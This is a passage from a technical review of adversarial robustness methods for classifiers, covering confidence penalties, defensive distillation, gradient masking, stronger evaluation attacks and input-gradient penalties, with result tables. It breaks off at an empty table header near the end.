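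| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 20-step PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The first squeezed network was 6.7 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained network when the attack used cross-entropy, but only 1.9 points more accurate when it used the margin loss. The smoothed network's apparent robustness depended heavily on the loss used in the attack. Its accuracy was the highest under the cross-entropy attack and the lowest under the margin attack.

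The networks in the table that Shafahi and colleagues trained with confidence penalties needed about a quarter as much computation as the adversarially trained network. They count that network's 80,000 training steps, each with a seven-step attack, as equivalent to 640,000 ordinary steps. Training with the penalties was less reliable, though, since strong logit squeezing often produced networks with low accuracy even on unaltered images.

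They also tested the second squeezed network with longer attacks using the margin loss. Its accuracy fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 45.33% at 40, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. This drop of almost nine points, which they describe as slight, put the network behind adversarial training, as they acknowledge. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* reports a much smaller change for a different adversarially trained network, from 45.3% at 20 steps to 45.2% at 1,000.

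Shafahi and colleagues ran several other checks for gradient masking. Restarting the cross-entropy attack from up to nine random points lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed the limit on the perturbation. These checks show that gradient masking didn't completely block PGD, but not that PGD found most of the adversarial examples within the limit. The team tested extra steps and extra restarts separately and didn't report an attack that combined them.

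The CIFAR-10 results don't show how much the noise contributed, because they include no networks trained with only noise or only a penalty. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* partly addresses this with a network trained using label smoothing and no noise. Its accuracy was 34.4% after 20 steps of PGD, but only 7.2% after 1,000. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, its accuracy was 8.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. Smoothing alone can therefore look fairly robust on CIFAR-10 under a short attack, although it scored zero on MNIST.

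These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is more accurate on unaltered images than every network in the table. It is also more accurate under AutoAttack than they are under 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test.

### A weak baseline on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues compared logit squeezing with a network adversarially trained using only two PGD steps, whereas the CIFAR-10 baseline used seven. They reported results only for attacks that used cross-entropy.

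| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing and noise, 80,000 steps | 69.80% | 22.91% | 18.09% |
| Squeezing and noise, 160,000 steps | 70.21% | 30.91% | 26.00% |
| Two-step adversarial training | 67.94% | 17.08% | 16.50% |

The better of the two squeezed networks took 28.8 hours to train, only 16% less than the 34.3 hours for the adversarially trained network. A stronger baseline would also have narrowed the gap in robustness. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, a smaller adversarially trained network had 23.6% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD at a slightly lower perturbation limit.

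That is still below the better squeezed network's 30.91%, so the weak baseline doesn't fully explain the result. But the squeezed network lost almost five points between 20 and 200 steps, while the adversarially trained one lost 0.6. The lead might have shrunk further under a margin-loss attack, as it did on CIFAR-10.

### Tests of similar networks with stronger attacks

Mosbach and colleagues had already tested a very similar method on MNIST in 2018, using logit squeezing with a weight of 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.5. Under a standard 40-step attack, their network had 70.6% accuracy, close to the 72.4% that Shafahi and colleagues later reported for the same settings. Mosbach and colleagues then used larger attack steps and many more random starting points.

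| MNIST network, l∞ limit 0.3 | Standard 40-step PGD | 200 larger steps | 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Most of the squeezed network's apparent robustness disappeared, while the adversarially trained network lost about seven points. The 5.0% was measured on a separately trained network, not on Shafahi and colleagues' own model. But the settings and starting accuracy were similar, so their MNIST figures were probably also far too high.

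The result also undermines another of their comparisons. They had found that adversarial training left about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the layer before the logits inactive, as did both penalties when combined with noise. But networks can evidently have similar numbers of inactive neurons, and small gradients at the original images, and still differ greatly in robustness.

On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed network initially had 27.0% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for adversarial training. Under their strongest attack, its accuracy fell to 1.7%, below the 6.7% for adversarial training. This tests the 2019 results less directly, because Mosbach and colleagues used a smaller network, much weaker squeezing and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

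*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides a clearer result for label smoothing without noise. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained with smoothing of 0.5 and attacked at 8/255 had 48.09% accuracy under FGSM, 10.86% under PGD and 0.00% under the paper's own attack, which first targets individual logits and then the gap between them. An adversarially trained network with 87.25% accuracy on unaltered images, the same as Shafahi and colleagues' baseline, still had 44.45% under AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues also concluded that label smoothing doesn't provide real or stable robustness.

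Kanai and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that confidence penalties do more than hide gradients. They used Square Attack, a gradient-free random search, to attack networks trained with a penalty but no noise. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a wide CIFAR-10 network had 30.2% accuracy with logit squeezing and 38.4% with label smoothing. An ordinary network had 0.2%, and an adversarially trained one had 59.7%.

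The penalties may well have made some adversarial examples rarer or moved them farther from the original images, making them harder to find by random search. But Square Attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Ma and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 0.00% on a smoothed network of the same architecture, although the strength of the smoothing may have differed. A penalty can therefore make a network harder to attack even when every image tested still has an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

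## When confidence hides adversarial examples from the attack

An attack can miss an adversarial example that lies well within its perturbation limit, and one of the simplest reasons is very high or very low confidence. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes when p is close to 1, and the probabilities hardly change with the input when the output is close to uniform. Training that pushes confidence towards either extreme can therefore raise a network's measured robustness without moving its decision boundaries.

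### How extreme confidence disrupts an attack

Grouped by logit, the input gradient of cross-entropy given earlier is

(p − 1)∇z_correct + Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ

where the sum runs over the rival classes. Every term shrinks as p approaches 1. Under an l∞ limit this does no harm by itself, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry in the gradient. The harm comes from rounding.

In the earlier two-class example, p = 0.9 and the logit gap is 2.197. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the rival class's probability to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, p then rounds to exactly 1, so the correct class's term drops out of the gradient and the attack follows only the rival's logit. Multiplying the logits by 50 instead reduces the rival's probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to 0. The whole gradient is then zero and PGD never leaves its starting point, although the nearest adversarial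 example is still 0.549 away.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make robust accuracy much lower.

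With three or more classes, the scale of the logits also affects the direction of the gradient. The cat picture had logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, so dog's term in the gradient gets 2.7 times the weight of truck's. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that ratio to about 22,000, while dividing them by 100 makes the two weights almost equal. Either direction may be the wrong one, depending on which class boundary is nearer. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and its accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

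Very low confidence especially hinders attacks that try a change and check whether the predicted probability falls. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) shrank the logits of a two-class text classifier until its predicted class had an average probability of 50.00007%. Just above 50%, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000006 percentage points apart, so only about a dozen distinguishable values lie between an average prediction and a tie. The attack therefore has little to guide it except rounding error.

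### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence whose apparent strength came largely from this kind of rounding. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature T, such as 100.
2. Record its probabilities for each training image, still at temperature T.
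3. Train a second network of the same design at temperature T, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The finished network is extremely confident, even though the method trains it on soft labels, as label smoothing does. During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual to offset the division by T, and step 4 then removes the division.

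Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed the drop to gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke the defense with a small change to the original attack. The original alters a few pixels at a time, choosing them by their effect on either the probabilities or the logits. Using the probabilities fails on a distilled network because their gradients round to zero. Using the logits fails because the attack gives every change in a logit equal weight. It may therefore reject a useful pixel because that pixel also raises the logit of a class the network would not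 predict anyway, and larger logits make this problem worse.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T and used the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. On MNIST, the modified attack made the distilled network predict a chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and altered 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels for an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so these results don't prove that distillation made the network weaker, but they show no sign that it protected the network.

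They soon followed this with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which compared seven objectives for an attacker. Cross-entropy performed worst. On MNIST, with a random target class, its perturbations had an average l2 length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the objective, and cross-entropy makes a good weight hard to find. Its gradient was about 500,000 times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image, so a weight large enough to start the attack moving is far too large by the end.

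The new attacks succeeded on every distilled network and image tested, under each of three norms. With random targets, distillation raised the average l2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems fair for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, so distillation may have had some real effect there, though far less than the original tests had suggested.

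They also varied the distillation temperature on MNIST. In the original work, the attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the new l2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05.

FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the attacker divided the logits by T, for reasons that remained unexplained. FGSM takes only one step, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness, but it does suggest that distillation changed more than the scale of the logits. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant meant to fix its weaknesses.

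### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Logit squeezing lowers confidence instead of raising it, as does its forerunner, clean logit pairing, which uses random pairs of unaltered images. Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with squeezing and noise, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and about 25% for noise alone.

The most striking result in "Adversarial Logit Pairing" came from training with a penalty on the squared distance between an image's logits and those of its adversarial version. The reported accuracy on ImageNet was 27.9% with perturbations limited to 16/255, against 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. The attacks took at most ten steps and aimed for one particular wrong class, which is harder for an attacker than causing any error.

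Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 steps. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the specific wrong class it targeted on 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the test refutes the released model's robustness but not, strictly, the original measurement.

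Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. In some cases, pairing had made the loss bumpier and lower near the original image. Attacks needed more steps to succeed on the paired network than on an ordinary one, but at 16/255 the accuracy of both networks fell to roughly 0%.

Mosbach and colleagues reduced a squeezed MNIST network's accuracy to 5.0% and found similar distortions in that network and in networks trained with clean logit pairing. A clean-pairing network had 62.4% accuracy under a standard 40-step attack, 29.1% under an attack with more and larger steps, and 4.1% when they repeated the stronger attack from 10,000 starting points. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above log 10, which guarantees a misclassification when there are ten classes.

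These failures occur because the gradient leads the attack to a local peak in the loss, short of the decision boundary. Vanishing gradients can't explain them, since squeezing keeps the logits small. Rescaling the logits doesn't remove such peaks. With two classes, at any temperature, cross-entropy rises as the logit gap falls, so the peaks stay in the same place.

Adversarial logit pairing held up better than the two methods that take less computation when Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks. On MNIST, it kept 88.9% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 88.0% for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 16/255, it kept 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. They couldn't tell whether these small gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adding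 the pairing term raised the accuracy of their best adversarially trained network only from 16.3% to 16.5%. Adversarial pairing also needs adversarial examples during training, so it doesn't offer the saving in computation that made squeezing attractive.

### Label smoothing against stronger attacks

Fu and colleagues found an even larger gap between weak and strong attacks on a smoothed network. They trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with a smoothing strength of α = 0.9, which gave the best result under 20-step PGD, and compared it with two adversarially trained networks. The attacks had an l∞ limit of 8/255.

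| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| Auto-PGD | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Diversified starts | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

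MultiTargeted restarts PGD 18 times and changes the target class between restarts. Auto-PGD, one of the four parts of AutoAttack, adjusts its own step size over 100 steps. The attack in the last row restarts 20 times and picks starting points that give varied logits.

The PGD results already suggested that the attack was missing adversarial examples. An attack with more steps normally finds more of them, but the smoothed network's accuracy rose from 64.01% at 10 steps to 74.83% at 20. FGSM, which takes a single large step, also fooled the network more often than 20-step PGD did. Fu and colleagues made each step smaller as they increased the number of steps, so PGD was probably getting stuck near the original image. The adversarially trained networks' accuracy showed no such rise between 10 and 20 steps.

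With smoothing at α = 0.9, the nine rival classes have nearly equal logits, so the strongest rival may change from one step to the next, which would leave the attack without a consistent direction. The much lower accuracy under MultiTargeted, which targets one rival class at a time, is consistent with this explanation. Vanishing gradients are not the cause here either. Smoothing sets a target of p = 0.19, where the factor 1 − p is still 0.81, and switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss made almost no difference.

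Fu and colleagues conclude that the starting point matters most, followed by the step size and then the loss. Their table can't really support that ranking, because the three strongest attacks differ from PGD in several ways at once. A separate test isolates the starting point better by running the original Carlini–Wagner l2 attack once from the unaltered image and once from an entirely black one. The smoothed network's accuracy fell from 37.83% with the unaltered image to 8.49% with the black one, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 43.14% to 42.12%.

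Ma and colleagues, whose attack reduced a smoothed network to 0.00%, describe the problem as imbalanced gradients. The margin loss has two terms, one lowering the correct logit and the other raising a rival's. If one term has a much larger gradient, it determines most of the signs in each PGD step. Suppose the correct logit falls steeply at first but soon levels off, while a rival's logit rises slowly all the way to the boundary. PGD follows the steep direction and stalls. Rescaling multiplies both terms by the same number, so the imbalance remains. Fu and colleagues think this explanation is too sweeping, but say they haven't found the underlying cause either.

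### Rescaled text classifiers

Experiments on text give the clearest demonstration that the scale of a model's logits alone can mislead an attack. Raina and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it with Textfooler, which replaces words in the review. They multiplied or divided the logits after training, which changed the model's confidence but not its predictions. They also tested DDi, a form of adversarial training, and found that it produced very confident models.

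An attacker can undo the rescaling in two ways. The first is calibration, in which the attacker picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on unaltered validation texts. The second is to search directly for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. In both cases the attacker creates adversarial texts using the rescaled copy, then gives them to the original model.

| Model | Textfooler, no correction | After calibration | After temperature search |
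|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | – | – |
| Ordinary, logits enlarged | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary, logits shrunk | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% |
| DDi | 56.54% | 18.36% | 18.88% |

Enlarging the logits tripled the measured robust accuracy, and calibration removed the whole gain. Shrinking them had a smaller effect on accuracy under Textfooler, and calibration didn't correct it. Shrinking had a larger effect under DeepWordBug, which changes individual characters. Accuracy rose from 20.11% to 32.18%, and the temperature search brought it back down to 21.98%.

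The DDi result matters most in practice because nobody had enlarged the model's logits on purpose. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to one training step, which divides each parameter gradient by its length. When they added this step to ordinary training and to two other kinds of adversarial training, the models again became extremely confident and appeared far more robust. Each time, calibration removed most of this apparent gain in robustness.

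### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues then tried to get a real gain in robustness by training at T = 200 and using the model at T = 1. This resembles defensive distillation without the first network. They calibrated every model before attacking it.

| Attack | Trained at T = 1 | Trained at T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56% | 87.55% |
| BAE | 32.40% | 35.83% |
| Textfooler | 18.79% | 26.83% |
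| PWWS | 21.36% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 35.18% |

BAE and PWWS are two more attacks that replace words. The results in both columns use gradient normalisation, which limited the loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews at high temperatures.

These gains can't come from a uniform change in scale, because calibration would remove it. Raina and colleagues call the gains genuine and explain that high-temperature training pushes the logits farther apart, which makes the predicted class harder to change. They don't account for the gradient gap, which may also have grown. The gains may still be real, since training at a different temperature produces a different network. But all four attacks are approximate searches that can miss adversarial examples, and calibration wouldn't correct a distorted loss surface like the one Mosbach and colleagues found. A modest improvement in robustness seems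 more likely than none, though its size is uncertain.

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, report much larger gains for images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 at different temperatures and attacked them all at T = 1, with l∞ perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
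| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At a training temperature of 100, PGD caused errors on less than 1% of the test images. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to training at high temperatures, which gives all the wrong classes similar weight and leaves an image's features about equally far from each of them. No wrong class then stands out as a target for an untargeted attack. They argue that using T = 1 in the attack keeps its gradients at full strength, so PGD measures the network's true sensitivity.

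But a network trained at T = 100 and attacked at T = 1 is in the same position as a distilled one. Its logits should be many times larger than usual, so PGD's gradients should mostly round to zero. The sudden jump between T = 10 and T = 30 is consistent with this explanation. In 32-bit arithmetic, a rival class's probability becomes zero once the logit gap passes about 100. If typical gaps are between 5 and 10 after ordinary training and grow in proportion to the temperature, they would be 50 to 100 at T = 10 and 150 to 300 at T = 30. Xuan and colleagues also observed that PGD hardly changed the logits of networks trained at high temperatures, as expected if the gradient were zero. Dividing the logits by the training temperature and repeating the attack would show whether this explanation is correct.

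Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks aren't robust to targeted attacks. They count AutoAttack's logit-ratio attack and FAB as effectively targeted, because both select a class to aim for. This concession undermines their main result, because a targeted attack that makes a network label a cat as a dog has also caused an error in the untargeted setting. A network can't be robust to untargeted perturbations if targeted attacks succeed within the same limit. The 94.29% therefore reflects PGD's failure to find adversarial examples.

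The Carlini–Wagner figures are not enough to support the claim. On the network trained at T = 1, accuracy was 19.19% under that attack and zero under PGD, so the Carlini–Wagner attack as configured was missing adversarial examples even on an ordinary network. The rise to 37.32% might include some real improvement, but it could equally mean that the attack missed more of them.

### What a scale-invariant loss can fix

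Switching to the margin loss stops high confidence from shrinking the gradient. The loss is still proportional to the logits, though, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient again. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides one logit gap by another:

DLR = −(z_correct − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture, the value is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000, or adding 1,000 to each, leaves it at −0.67. The value is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses needs four.

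Croce and Hein combined the new loss with Auto-PGD, which addresses a separate weakness of PGD, its fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein tested both changes on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to withstand l∞ attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

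| Loss | Best version of PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy made a bigger difference than improving the step size. The two logit-based losses were close on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Scale probably doesn't explain all of that difference, because PGD under an l∞ limit uses only the signs of the gradient, and ordinary rescaling doesn't change those signs for the margin loss. DLR's denominator also changes the direction of the attack, favouring points where the two largest logits are close together and the third is well below them.

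Xu and colleagues removed the effect of scale in another way. A network's final layer computes each logit from a feature vector, a weight vector and a bias term, and their attack uses only the angle between the two vectors. They say its gradient can never vanish, but they prove this only for the softmax factor, and the angles could still be insensitive to the input. The attack also ignores the bias terms and the lengths of the weight vectors, both of which can affect the network's decision.

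None of these losses removes local peaks or identifies which rival class the attack should target. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network still had 74.10% accuracy under PGD with the margin loss, although nearly every test image had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

### Tests that separate real gains from apparent ones

Rescaling the logits takes less work than any other test. The attacker divides them by several powers of ten, or by a calibrated temperature, and creates adversarial examples on the rescaled copy of the model. Any input that fools the copy also fools the original, so if accuracy drops, the earlier figure was too high. If accuracy doesn't drop, the test has ruled out only one kind of masking.

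Using several losses is more informative when the evaluator combines the results image by image, as AutoAttack does, because different attacks succeed on different images and an average over the attacks would hide this. Targeting each wrong class in turn guards against the problem of equally strong rival classes, and AutoAttack does this for nine target classes in both its DLR and FAB attacks. Croce and Hein ran the full ensemble on more than 50 published networks. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and the result was more than ten percentage points lower for 13 networks.

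Evaluators also need to vary the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. Mosbach and colleagues searched over a grid of step sizes and step counts before adding restarts, because the default settings were poor for their squeezed network. Engstrom and colleagues saw accuracy drop significantly just from raising the original evaluation code's 20 steps to 100. Evaluators can stop when further effort no longer lowers the accuracy.

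Gradient-free attacks can expose a network whose gradients are zero or misleading, but some get stuck at the same local maxima of the loss as PGD. SPSA, which estimates gradients, reduced the accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network only to 54.1% from a single starting point, while PGD with 10,000 starts reduced it to 5.0%. Square Attack doesn't climb the loss surface by estimating gradients, but AutoAttack's default version of it stops after 5,000 queries and can miss rare adversarial examples.

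Transferred attacks don't use the defended network's gradients. Fu and colleagues created PGD examples on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and tested the other networks on them. The smoothed network classified 8.15% correctly, but 74.83% when PGD attacked it directly. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without, so a reversal this large is strong evidence of gradient masking. The adversarially trained network classified 85.15% of the same transferred images correctly.

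How well adversarial examples transfer depends on their strength. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner required the wrong class's logit to exceed the others by a chosen margin on the first network. Almost all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at a margin of 20, but a distilled network required a margin of 40. Raina and colleagues found that transferred texts lowered the DDi model's accuracy, but less than correcting its temperature did.

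Surviving a transferred attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than failing one is of vulnerability. Kannan and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network had 96.8% accuracy under transferred PGD, slightly above the 96.0% they reported for adversarial training. But they created the adversarial examples on a separately trained network, and the attack may have failed because the examples weren't designed for the squeezed one.

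## What input-gradient penalties achieve, alone and with output penalties

Input-gradient penalties have held up much better under strong attacks than confidence penalties. In 2019, they gave clearly less robustness than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. By 2024, a penalised network came within five percentage points of an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The penalised network had smooth activation functions and was trained on softened labels. The activation functions mattered a great deal, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the labels.

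### Early bounds and a faster penalty

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out when a small gradient is enough to protect an image. Let m(x) be the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The network is right as long as m is positive, and no perturbation shorter than ε can cause an error if

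(m(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇m(x)‖ ≥ ε

Here ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations up to size ε. A robust network therefore needs a wide margin, a small gradient and little curvature. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω(ε) by sampling, so in practice the result is a rough measure of robustness and not a guarantee.

They also give a simpler bound, m(x)/G, where G is the largest gradient norm of m anywhere. This bound falls to zero as the softmax temperature becomes very low. They argue that it also does so as the temperature becomes very high, but this is incorrect. Their outputs are probabilities, so in the two-class example with p = 0.9 and ν = 4 the bound is 0.40. Lowering the temperature by multiplying the logits by four reduces the bound to 0.125, while the true distance stays at 0.549. Raising the temperature by dividing the logits by ten shrinks m and G almost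 in proportion, and the bound rises to 0.547.

Their main practical contribution was a faster way to compute the penalty. They approximate the squared gradient norm by

((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

where d is the unit vector along the loss gradient and h is a short step of 0.01. Training treats d as fixed, so it needs two ordinary backward passes instead of double backpropagation. This made it about 50% faster on CIFAR-10. The estimate also picks up curvature along the step, so it discourages some of the nonlinearity that ω measures.

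The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ReLU networks, converted from error rates. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the most successful attack on each image. The penalised networks used the l1 version of the penalty, which suits l∞ attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | l∞ limit 2/255 | l∞ limit 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
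| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.06 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.10 |

Adversarial training at 2/255 beat the stronger penalty on all three accuracy measures, but took twice as long. At 8/255, the network trained for that limit led by almost 13 points. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%, which understates the gap at 8/255.

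Under l2 attacks, the most heavily penalised network was more robust, as measured by the average distance to an adversarial example, which was 0.81 compared with 0.74 for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. But the adversarially trained networks had trained against l∞ attacks, and the penalised network classified only 79.69% of unaltered images correctly.

The faster method also made training on ImageNet feasible. A penalised ResNet-50 took 33.87 hours to train on four GPUs, compared with 20.30 hours for an ordinary one. Under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255, the correct class was among the penalised network's top five predictions for 47.21% of images, but at 8/255 this fell to 4.07%. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare it with.

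### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much closer to adversarial training with a very simple penalty. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image network built from attention layers, to minimise

0.8L + 1.2ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. If the loss were linear in the input, ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ would be exactly the most that an attacker could add to it within the l∞ limit. With both weights set to 1, this objective would then be the same as adversarial training.

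Training started from a network already trained on ImageNet and continued for 100 epochs. The adversarially trained network used for comparison had the same starting point and was trained with three PGD steps. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
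| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and each batch took 63% as long (1.85 seconds compared with 2.94). Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to about 76.2%. The two methods performed almost equally well at smaller perturbation limits, though adversarial training might have done better there if it had targeted those limits.

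Single-step adversarial training, the obvious alternative with similar compute, led to catastrophic overfitting in the same setting, while the penalised network did not overfit in this way. At one point, the transformer trained on FGSM examples had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

The penalised network did not show the signs of gradient masking common in networks trained with confidence penalties. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Adding Auto-PGD with the untargeted, scale-invariant loss and an untargeted version of FAB raised it by 0.08 points. The network's accuracy was 63.59% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network and 54% when PGD attacked it directly, so direct access helped the attacker, as expected without gradient masking.

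The remaining gap seems to come from how the networks behave away from the training images. At the original images, the two robust networks had the same average gradient norm, 0.31, and nearly the same curvature. But as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved each image towards an adversarial one, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. They suggest that this network may have overfitted to the unaltered images, the only ones at which training measured its gradient.

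In 2017, Varga and colleagues had considered the danger that a large network could be flat at every training point and steep in between. They trained a small network on 100 noisy points from a sine curve, with a penalty on the gradient of its output, and found that the whole learned curve became smoother. The network could learn a stepped curve, and did when they supplied each point twice, 0.001 apart, but training with the penalty alone did not produce one. The ImageNet results suggest that smoothing also spreads beyond the training points in large networks, but not quite far enough to match adversarial training.

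On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the network trained with the penalty scored 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for the adversarially trained network. It was more accurate on unaltered images, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. However, the adversarial training baseline was weak, which makes the penalty look better than it should. Pan and Yao's benchmark of fast methods recorded 50.49% for PGD training of a small network.

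### Why smooth activation functions matter

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to the output of each unit. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU and SiLU have a similar shape without the corner. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on a trained ResNet-50. Replacing its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs reduced accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned each new version for three epochs and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained every version for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or adversarially.

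| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
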